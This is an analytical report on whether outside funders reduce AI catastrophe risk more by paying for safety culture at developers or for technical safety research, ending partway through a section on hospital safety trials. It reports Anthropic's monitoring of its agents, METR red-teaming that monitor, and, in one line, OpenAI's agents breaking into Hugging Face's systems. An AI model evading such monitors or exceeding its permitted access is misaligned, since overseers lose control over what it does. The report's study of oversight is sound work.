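# The cost-effectiveness of funding safety culture at AI developers versus technical AI safety research

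## What is being compared and what is spent on it now

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including a loss of human control over it. "Developers" here means the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Foundations, governments and private donors give money to make an AI catastrophe less likely. They can fund technical safety research, which is research into methods of making AI systems behave as intended. They can also fund efforts to improve safety culture at developers, so that these companies are more careful and stop when something looks wrong, even if stopping is expensive. The question is which kind of spending reduces risk more per dollar.

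### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test for which the operators had disabled safety systems and held the reactor in an unstable state. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the term in its report on the accident that year. In 1991 it defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. In 1992 the group revised its account of Chernobyl, putting far more weight on flaws in the reactor's design, which specialists had known about but the operators had not. It found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as in the control room. The accident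 that gave rise to the term therefore had both technical and cultural causes, which are hard to separate.

For AI developers, safety culture can be defined more plainly as the shared habits, incentives and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger when safety requires time or money. That last condition is the most important part of the definition, since almost any company will favour safety when it is free. A worrying result a week before a launch, for example, would test a company's safety culture.

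An organisation with a good safety culture records its near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and learns from them. Without that culture, people may come to see the same events as proof that the system can cope. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from safe practice because none has yet led to disaster. High-reliability organisations, by contrast, run dangerous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The standard examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

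Safety climate, written safety policies and regulation are easy to confuse with safety culture. Safety climate is what staff say about safety in their workplace when surveyed. It is the usual measure of safety culture because questionnaires are cheap and culture is hard to observe, but staff can be wrong about their employer or afraid to answer frankly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all have written safety policies that deal with dangerous capabilities. However, a developer can publish an excellent policy that its managers then ignore under pressure. Regulation uses law and penalties to influence developers from outside. A law can require a policy or an audit, and may well improve culture in the end, but campaigning for laws is a third kind of spending, which this comparison excludes.

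### Technical safety research

Technical safety research studies methods for making AI systems behave as intended, and for testing and monitoring whether they do. Its best-known branch is alignment. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment as steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour.

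A second branch, AI control, assumes that alignment may have failed and looks for ways to stop a model that may be trying to do harm. One method is to have a monitor check each action before it takes effect and block the suspicious ones. Anthropic runs such a system over its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company screened more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

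The third example is evaluations, in which researchers test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as mount a cyberattack, before the developer decides whether to release it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs such tests, for the view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Technical safety research lowers risk only through adoption, a developer's actual use of an available safety method. It can also have a capability side effect, making AI systems more powerful or speeding their release. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. When no adequate safety method exists, a careful developer's only option is holding back, which means delaying or stopping training or release until there is one.

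### The next dollar

A funder deciding today cannot change what earlier money bought, so the relevant measure is marginal cost-effectiveness, the risk reduction bought by the next dollar, rather than the average over all dollars spent. The two can differ widely, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose that $400 million of technical research has lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.001 points per million dollars. The best projects are already funded, so another $10 million would lower it by only 0.004 points. Suppose also that a small auditing group has spent $10 million and lowered the chance by 0.005 points. The group now has its staff and contacts in place, so another $10 million would lower it by 0.006 points. The next $10 million would therefore achieve 50% more if spent on auditing, even though research has achieved twice as much per dollar so far.

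The result can reverse again depending on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. If the developer would have paid for half of that auditing itself, the grant adds only half the work, worth about 0.003 points, and research is ahead. Economists call it crowding out when outside money replaces what the developer would have spent anyway. This is as much a risk for research grants as for audits, because developers also employ safety researchers and fund some outside ones.

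Money may also not be the scarcest resource. The head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main constraint on the work, with more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an extra $10 million for either kind of work may go partly to higher salaries, and the marginal return will be lower than a typical project's budget suggests.

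### What an outside funder can pay for

A foundation can commission research that may produce a method or a finding, but it cannot commission a safety culture in the same way, because the habits that make up a culture grow out of decisions that only the developer's managers make. These include whom to promote, whether to move a launch date, and whether to thank or punish an engineer who reports a near miss.

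A foundation also cannot match the money behind the commercial pressure on those decisions. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note for the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on compute (computing power) and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in all of 2026 would cover about nine days of spending at that rate.

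A funder therefore has to work through other people, who influence the developer from outside or with its permission. The main channels are these:

- Audits and inspections, in which outside experts examine a developer's practices or its safety claims and report what they find.
- Ratings, in which a research group scores developers against one another on published criteria and relies on customers, recruits and journalists to take notice.
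- Support for whistleblowers, which gives employees who see a danger legal advice and a safer way to report it.
- Programmes for developers' staff, such as training and workshops that bring engineers and managers the safety practice of other hazardous industries.
- Advice on safety management, in which specialists help a developer set up incident reporting, clear lines of responsibility and someone with the authority to stop a release.

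The word "audit" covers several different jobs. Proposals for international agreements on AI commonly set requirements for models, security and governance practices, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend complementary audits of all three. Only a governance audit directly examines how the organisation makes decisions. Auditing a model is close to technical research, and the same people often do both.

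METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, is the clearest case. Its *Featured Research* lists six pieces of work on developers' systems and safety claims between October 2025 and August 2026. In one, METR's staff red-teamed Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, attacking it to find weak points. Another investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a third, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. The review examined how an organisation reasons about danger, and it required technical researchers.

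A donor can pay for outside inspectors' time but not for their access, because every channel that needs inside information also needs the developer's consent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access to their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, for METR's latest study, Anthropic invited the group in, supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and then redacted parts of the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work".

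This comparison is for outside funders. A developer dividing its own budget faces a different choice, because its managers can change incentives and deadlines directly and lose mainly time and revenue by doing so. They also choose which safety methods to adopt. The developer's own spending still matters to an outside funder because it determines how much of a grant is crowded out.

### Philanthropic and public money

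Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These totals combine technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and supporting the institutions they work in), so they overstate spending on research itself by an amount that Coefficient Giving does not disclose.

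The largest item is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. It is the biggest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that did early work on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. A further $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

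Other donors are growing as well. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for small grants, lists estimates for 13 funders, which total about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough. Some dollars are counted twice because one funder on the list gives to another. Two of the 13 have no figure for 2025, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The totals also include work on AI policy and other subjects outside this comparison. The digest's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, compared with the funder's own $351 million, because it includes all of two grant funds, one of which is not confined to AI. The public database of grants is also of little help because it omits the grants to Resolution and Redwood.

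The second-largest entry for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds 26 percent of OpenAI. Observer (2026) reported that the foundation pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" in October 2025 and promised to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. AI resilience covers model safety, defences against biological threats and the protection of young users. In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. It had not published a list of them by 1 November, and Manifund's figure of $250 million for the year is an estimate.

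Public funding is smaller and is mixed with company money. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs, has more than £27 million for alignment research. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. Researchers receive computing power and academic mentoring as well as cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised further compute, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

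Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure covers giving of every kind, not only to AI safety. Stan infers that independent scrutiny of the developers comes to depend on their market value.

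### How much goes to organisational practice at developers

None of the totals above lists safety culture separately, so an estimate has to start from individual items, few of which have a published amount. The item with the clearest amount is a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. The prize will go to whoever starts a system of independently supervised inspections between AI developers, aimed at security risks that arise before a model's release. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it. The German-based GTR AI Safety Fund names the AI Whistleblower Initiative as a grantee but doesn't publish the amount. The Astralis Foundation is still scoping a programme on the oversight of AI companies.

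Coefficient Giving funds Redwood as a technical laboratory, but the table includes it because OpenAI brought it in alongside METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood's new grant is worth about $35 million a year, and its row is based on the assumption that 5% to 20% of this pays for investigating developers' conduct. The remaining rows are guesses at the running costs of a few small organisations.

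| Spending in 2026, $ million | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for inspections between developers | 0 | 5 | 20 | Nobody wins it this year; Tallinn's minimum; the full prize |
| Redwood's investigations | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5, 10 or 20 percent of about $35 million |
| METR's reviews of developers | 3 | 8 | 20 | Guess |
| Support for whistleblowers | 1 | 2 | 5 | Guess; the grantee is public, the amount is not |
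| Ratings, staff programmes, management advice | 1 | 3 | 10 | Guess |
| Total | 7 | 22 | 62 | |

The middle figure is a little over 1 percent of the $1.85 billion total of Manifund's entries for 2026, and the range is from 0.4 to just over 3 percent. The grant to Resolution alone is about seven times the middle figure, although it will presumably last more than a year.

Only the first two rows rest on published amounts, and even there the shares are assumptions. A single unlisted grant could change the total by half. The total depends as much on the definition as on the data. Counting only attempts to change habits from within, through training and management advice, gives $3 million or less, while counting everything that METR and Redwood do gives well over $50 million. In any of these cases, the total is tens of millions of dollars at most, compared with a field that spends well over a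 billion.

That could change quickly. In *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, Coefficient Giving observes that aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, and finance has independent auditors, while AI until recently had nothing like them. Manifund lists the funding on offer as ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million. One award to an auditing body at the top of that range would be three times the high estimate.

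### What developers spend themselves

Developers disclose little about their safety budgets, and what they disclose concerns technical work. The most specific figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which in September 2026 proposed regular public measures, including how the company divides its computing power. In one sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent. Both figures cover safety work in general, not just the monitoring of agents. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Anthropic considers them conservative, because compute that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

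Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Part of that serves customers, and the share spent on research is not public. If research accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the total, 6 percent of research spending is roughly $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year. One developer's safety compute may thus be about as large as the total that all philanthropic funders expect to give. There is therefore a serious possibility that any grant for research Anthropic would want to do anyway would displace the company's own spending.

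The 6 percent figure is one company's own count for one week. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. According to a summary by Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

Head counts are a second, cruder measure. In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist reports that the developers declined to supply staff numbers, so she asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people who work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of more than 11,000 employees, even though it counted broadly, including temporary fellows and outsiders who hunt for bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called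 the estimate too low but offered no numbers of their own. Anthropic objected to its figure of 119, saying that safety work is spread across all its main teams.

Anthropic's objection has some merit, more for culture than for research. If every engineer at a company took safety seriously, the company would not need a separate department, and a search of job titles would find nothing. These figures would also omit the largest expense of a good safety culture. A developer that delays a release by a month to run one more test may give up more revenue than its safety team costs in a year, without any change in the compute share or the head count.

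## How each kind of spending could reduce risk: the theory

Technical safety research can produce a safety method, while safety culture influences whether a developer uses that method and what the developer does if no method exists. The model below, which is original to this report, assigns a probability to each of these outcomes. It cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but it shows which facts determine whether research or culture is more cost-effective to fund.

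### One developer

Consider a single developer that is about to train a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

- T is the chance that an adequate safety method exists in time.
- C is the chance that the developer adopts the method if it exists.
- H is the chance that the developer holds back if no adequate method exists.

The outcome is safe if a method exists and the developer adopts it, or if no method exists and the developer holds back. Therefore

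P(safe) = T·C + (1 − T)·H

Culture affects both C and H, because a company loses time and money whether it adopts a method or holds back. It usually loses far more by holding back, so H is probably lower than C at most companies.

The model simplifies a good deal. It treats every method as either adequate or useless. It assumes that a developer that doesn't use an available method goes ahead anyway, and it counts this as unsafe even though the developer might avoid harm by luck. It counts holding back as safe, although in practice a delay helps only if someone uses the time to find a method.

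Others have drawn similar distinctions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* separates "safety tech", which lets a developer get more safety for the same loss of usefulness, from "safety budget", the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety. The budget covers safeguards that sacrifice little usefulness and, at the other extreme, not training or deploying a model at all, so it corresponds to C and H together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, divides the problem into safety progress, capability restraint and risk evaluation. Safety progress resembles T and capability restraint resembles H. Risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous a system is, has no separate term in this report, but a developer that lacks it may adopt an inadequate method or fail to see that it should hold back.

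### The value of the next dollar

Let T′ be the amount by which one more dollar of research raises T, and let C′ and H′ be the amounts by which one more dollar spent on culture raises C and H. Then

Value of a dollar of research = T′(C − H)

Value of a dollar spent on culture = T·C′ + (1 − T)·H′

The formula for research contains a difference because a new method changes the probability that the developer is safe from H to C. Research is therefore worth little if the developer would not adopt the method, or would have held back without it. If H were higher than C, research would do harm, because a cautious company would have an excuse to go ahead without putting the method into practice.

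The formula for culture is a weighted average of C′ and H′. Willingness to adopt a method matters more if one is likely to exist, and willingness to hold back matters more if not. Culture spending that improves both has some value whether or not the research produces a method.

Funding research is more cost-effective than funding safety culture when T′(C − H) is larger than T·C′ + (1 − T)·H′, and the two are equally cost-effective when these expressions are equal.

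As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that T = 0.5, C = 0.6 and H = 0.1, so the chance of a safe outcome is 0.35. Suppose also that $10 million spent on research raises T by 0.005, while the same amount spent on culture raises C by 0.01 and H by 0.005. The research spending then raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. The culture spending raises it by 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075, three times as much. The research would have to raise T by 0.015 to match that.

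That lead follows directly from the assumption that spending on culture changes C twice as much as spending on research changes T, so it is not evidence for funding culture.

### Four developers

Several companies train advanced AI, and a catastrophe at any one of them would harm everyone. Suppose that there are four developers with the same C and H as before, that they decide independently, and that all four must be safe. A published method is available to all of them, so they share one T. The chance that all four are safe is

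P(all safe) = T·C⁴ + (1 − T)·H⁴

or about 0.065. The $10 million of research now gains 0.005 × (0.6⁴ − 0.1⁴), about 0.00065. The culture money reaches only one developer and gains 0.5 × 0.6³ × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1³ × 0.005, about 0.0011. Culture's lead shrinks from 3 times to about 1.7.

That drop comes entirely from holding back. If no method exists, one developer's restraint prevents a catastrophe only if the other three also hold back, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Raising H at a single company therefore does almost nothing to reduce risk. That leaves the proportional changes in C and T to compare. The culture money raises one developer's C by about 1.7 percent, and the research money raises T by 1 percent.

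The effect of culture spending depends heavily on which developer receives it. In the last two rows of this table, three careful developers (C = 0.8) and a careless one (C = 0.2) replace the four identical developers.

| Invented case, $10 million each | Research gains | Culture gains | Culture's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 3.0 times |
| Four alike, culture money reaches one | 0.00065 | 0.0011 | 1.7 times |
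| Four alike, culture money improves all four equally | 0.00065 | 0.0043 | 6.7 times |
| Three careful and one careless, money reaches the careless one | 0.00051 | 0.0026 | 5.0 times |
| Three careful and one careless, money reaches a careful one | 0.00051 | 0.00064 | 1.3 times |

The same improvement is worth four times as much at the careless developer as at a careful one, because the other companies' care achieves nothing if that one fails. But the careless developer is also the least likely to admit auditors or trainers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, under many assumptions, subsidizing computing power does more good at the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will give up less safety to compete.

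These figures also depend on developers being independent of one another. If developers copy one another's safety practices, a change at one company spreads, and spending on culture reduces risk by more than the table shows. If a company that becomes more careful falls behind less careful rivals, the spending reduces risk by less.

### Arguments for spending on culture

David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) argues that culture is critical for many other safety efforts, because people who do not care about safety turn most safety measures into box-ticking. For example, carmakers have cheated on emissions tests, and fraudulent companies have passed audits. If AI developers behave this way, better safety methods will change little. In the model, this argument concerns C, because research loses its value as C falls towards H.

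However, the value of safety culture also depends on research. Without an adequate method, one careful developer's restraint achieves almost nothing in the four-developer case unless the others also hold back. The argument from precondition therefore shows that research and culture complement each other, but it shows which should receive the next dollar only if C is close to zero or to H. At C = 0.6, a new method still has most of its potential value.

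C also depends on more than culture. A company that would refuse a safeguard that causes a month's delay may accept one that causes an hour's, so research that reduces the time or money an existing method takes can raise C without changing anybody's attitude. With the invented numbers for one developer, research that raised C by 0.01 in this way would gain 0.005, twice as much as the research in the example. According to Redwood's analysis, a few people inside AI companies, implementing techniques that need few resources, are reasonably likely to be an important source of risk reduction. The analysis also favours AI control because outsiders can check it more reliably than alignment, which makes it more useful at a company whose commitment is doubtful.

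Another argument for funding culture is that it is neglected. Organisational practice at developers receives only about 1 percent of philanthropic spending on AI safety, so more of its best projects should still be unfunded than in research. In the model, this makes C′ and H′ large compared with T′. Suppose that each doubling of spending in a field reduces risk by the same amount, and that research receives 50 times as much money as culture. An extra dollar is then a 50 times larger proportional increase for culture than for research. It would reduce risk more in research only if doubling research spending reduced risk more than 50 times as much as doubling culture spending.

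This reasoning assumes that the neglected field contains good projects that lack only money. Funders may not have funded safety culture because they found nothing that works or because developers would not give them access. In either case, the first dollars spent would achieve little.

The remaining argument for culture is that it may protect against dangers nobody has foreseen. Researchers mostly work on failures they can describe in advance, and a method for one failure may be useless against another. An organisation that encourages people to report anything odd, and lets them stop work while someone investigates, has some protection even against problems it has never imagined. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the study of past disasters to argue that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification, because danger arises from how people,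 machines and incentives interact. It recommends senior safety posts, rewards for persistent critics and self-examination after near misses. The paper rejects the idea of existential risk from AI, so it supports the general principle but not the claim that culture would prevent the catastrophe that concerns these funders.

In the model, T is close to zero for an unforeseen danger, so the value of culture depends almost entirely on H′, the smaller of its two effects in the example. Holding back also requires somebody to notice the danger. If the first failure is the catastrophe, there will have been no near miss to warn staff, and if AI systems act faster than people can follow, staff will need monitoring tools that only technical research can supply. Some technical research, particularly AI control, also helps against unknown failures.

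### Arguments for spending on research

Research has the advantage that a published method is a public good. One company's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and it remains available after a change of chief executive or the collapse of the company that first used it. A culture programme has to start again at each developer and may not survive a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little incentive to pay for reducing them. This supports outside funding for both research and culture.

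The model already includes the advantage of reach, because all four developers share T. But some developers may not adopt an available method. With C = 0.6, the chance that all four adopt it is only 13 percent. Uneven adoption could also do harm if careful companies accept a method that slows them down while careless ones ignore it and take the lead. Methods can go out of date when developers change how they build AI systems. The lasting benefit of research therefore depends on the kind of method as well as on whether it is published.

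Culture is also hard for an outsider to buy, and not only because a company's habits depend on its managers. Manheim, who favours work on culture, lists several obstacles that are particular to AI:

- People in the field disagree about what the risks are, whereas a safety culture usually needs some agreement about them.
- Most of the serious risks are rare, lie in the future and fall mainly on others, so daily work gives staff few reminders.
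- Other industries build safe habits through routines such as checklists, which suit familiar dangers better than new ones.
- AI companies took many of their norms from universities, where few researchers consider the dangers of their work, and from start-ups, where speed is a virtue.

Rules do not necessarily solve this problem. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* warns that staff learn to ignore safety rules that seem pointless, and that restrictions meant only to slow a company down cannot build an internal culture. If so, C′ and H′ in the model would be far smaller than in the example, and possibly zero.

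This difficulty lowers the odds that a culture programme will succeed, but it does not settle whether research is the better use of money. Suppose that the $10 million culture programme has either the full effect in the example or none at all. With one developer, it is as cost-effective as research if it has a one-in-three chance of working. With four identical developers, it needs a chance of about 60 percent. Both thresholds are demanding for a programme that nobody has tried at an AI company.

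### Competition between developers

Competition may be the most serious problem for culture spending. A developer that becomes more careful may lose customers and staff to one that does not, and its managers then come under pressure to reverse the change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an early model of this competition by Armstrong and colleagues (2016). In the model, each competitor can gain speed by cutting safety, and each cut encourages rivals to cut safety too.

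Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between three developers. The race starts when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable, while the share spent on safety research is fixed at 5 percent. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stood to gain.

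Gan defines the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the level of capability and Ḟ is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger of having systems of that capability, and k(F)·Ḟ is the extra danger of training stronger ones. S is the accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower race gives developers more safety knowledge at each level, but it also exposes them to the danger for longer.

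In Gan's baseline case, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule setting the research share that best serves their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. If every developer instead raised its safety share to 25 percent, without a limit on speed, the chance would fall only to 53.6 percent. If one developer alone adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so the industry would get only part of the benefit of a common rule.

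These results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose the assumed speed. The weak effect of extra safety work also depends on an assumption, that five times the computing power for safety makes knowledge grow only about 60 percent faster. Even so, both here and in the four-developer calculation above, restraint has great value when every company practises it but little when only one does.

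In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speed as before, but audits could still lower risk by increasing safety effort. In the terms used here, such audits might raise C while leaving H unchanged.

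Experimental evidence supports part of this mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A company that loses its lead by being cautious might therefore become less cautious. However, the participants were playing a simplified game and did not have to consider staff, laws or reputation, as a company does.

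Competition can also erode the benefits of research, so it is a weaker argument for funding research over culture. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company. The breakthrough makes any given system safer, so developers may respond by building more powerful and riskier ones, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and competition can make it cancel the whole benefit. It doesn't happen when companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can.

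Small safety improvements may therefore help most at the companies that care least about safety, since those companies are already running at their limit. The three-probability model implies the opposite, because careless companies have a low C. The models differ because Trager's assumes that companies will use the improvement and predicts how they will respond, whereas C is the chance that they use it at all. A cheap method that improves a product might help at a careless company under both models. A careless company probably wouldn't use an expensive method, and a more careful company that did might take extra risks.

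The race may also be less destructive than it looks. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the example of two countries that could build superintelligence. Suppose you lead one of them, and you face a 50 percent chance of extinction if you build it first and a 60 percent chance if your rival does, but only a 10 percent chance if both go slowly. If your rival rushes, you have reason to rush. If your rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 points to the risk of extinction, so you may well prefer to go slowly too. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, so mutual restraint can last once it exists. Carlsmith notes that this fails if one side does not believe in the danger.

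Research can help bring about that restraint in a model of two competing firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a safety threshold advances at a steady rate and that any firm pushing capability beyond it exposes both firms to disaster. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms pace instead, waiting for safety to catch up. In between, either can happen. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible in more cases, because a firm gives up less by waiting. Research can therefore raise H as well as T, an effect that the simple model omits. But it cannot guarantee restraint, since the firms may still race even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

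Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Audits and whistleblowing can therefore help beyond the company concerned, by showing competitors that its restraint is real. However, partial transparency can backfire. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, quicker detection can give a firm reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, which undermines an agreement that would otherwise have held. Even quicker detection makes stopping stable again.

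### Crowding out

If a share k of a grant replaces the developer's own spending, the grant's direct value is (1 − k) times the value in the formulas above. In the one-developer example, if half of the research grant replaced the developer's spending, the culture grant would have 6 times the direct value of the research grant, up from 3 times. If instead two thirds of the culture grant replaced the developer's spending, the two grants would have equal direct value.

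The share probably varies more within each kind of spending than between them. Developers have commercial reasons to pay for research that keeps their products from misbehaving in front of customers, and those reasons become stronger after a public incident. They have less reason to pay for long-term theory, or for methods that would mainly help their rivals. Similarly, a company may be willing to hire consultants to improve its incident reporting, but it will not usually pay for a critical public audit or for lawyers for whistleblowing employees. A funder can reduce crowding out by choosing work that developers need but are unwilling to fund.

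The effect of a grant also depends on how the developer uses the money it saves. Little is lost if the money goes to other safety work, but if it goes to making models more powerful, the grant has indirectly paid for that. A less visible form of crowding out occurs when outside research prevents small failures that would have frightened companies into spending more on safety themselves. Such research may partly replace safety work that companies would have done later, which would make its benefit smaller than it appears.

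### Capability side effects and false reassurance

The three-probability model does not represent time explicitly, but T captures the effect of research that also advances AI capabilities, because faster progress leaves less time to find an adequate method. Suppose that a $10 million project raises T by 0.005 directly and lowers it by 0.002 by speeding up development. The net gain in the one-developer example is then 0.0015 instead of 0.0025. If the speedup lowered T by more than the research directly raised it, the project would increase the risk.

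The size of this effect depends on the project, and evaluation work mostly avoids it. Capability gains can also have a safety benefit at a responsible company. According to Redwood's analysis, a developer that shares the funder's concerns but is short of time will spend more on safety as its position improves. According to the same analysis, this benefit is weaker than it first appears because advances soon spread to competitors.

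Culture spending can do similar harm by giving false reassurance. A company with safety training, a reporting system and friendly auditors may look careful without changing any important decision. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can perform risk management as an end in itself, without reducing the risk. Redwood similarly argues that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will do whatever satisfies them, which may be safety theatre. If governments and employees relax as a result, the company faces less pressure to stop when it should, and H falls. With T = 0.5, a programme that raised C by 0.01 and lowered H by the same amount would achieve nothing.

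A funder can reduce this danger by paying for scrutiny that the company does not control and by judging a programme on the company's actual decisions, such as delaying a launch. Funding research requires the same caution, because a new monitoring method may lead a worried board to approve a system it would otherwise have held back, even if the engineers apply the method badly or it has undiscovered faults.

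## Trials of safety-culture programmes in hospitals and workplaces

Nobody has run a controlled trial of a safety-culture programme at an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from hospitals and, less often, other workplaces, where infections, deaths and injuries are common enough to compare with and without a programme. Some programmes had large effects at first but much smaller ones when governments extended them to a whole health system. Most combined an effort to change habits with a specific safety procedure, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from culture.

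### Bloodstream infections in Michigan

Many patients in intensive care have a central venous catheter, a thin tube that delivers drugs and fluids into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) estimated that such infections killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States. They tested the Keystone project, a programme to prevent these infections, in units that held 85 percent of Michigan's intensive care beds.

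The procedural half of the programme consisted of five steps that American health authorities already recommended:

- washing hands;
- using full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes;
- cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine;
- avoiding the groin as the insertion site where possible;
- removing catheters that the patient no longer needs.

Hospitals put the supplies on a single cart and gave staff a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

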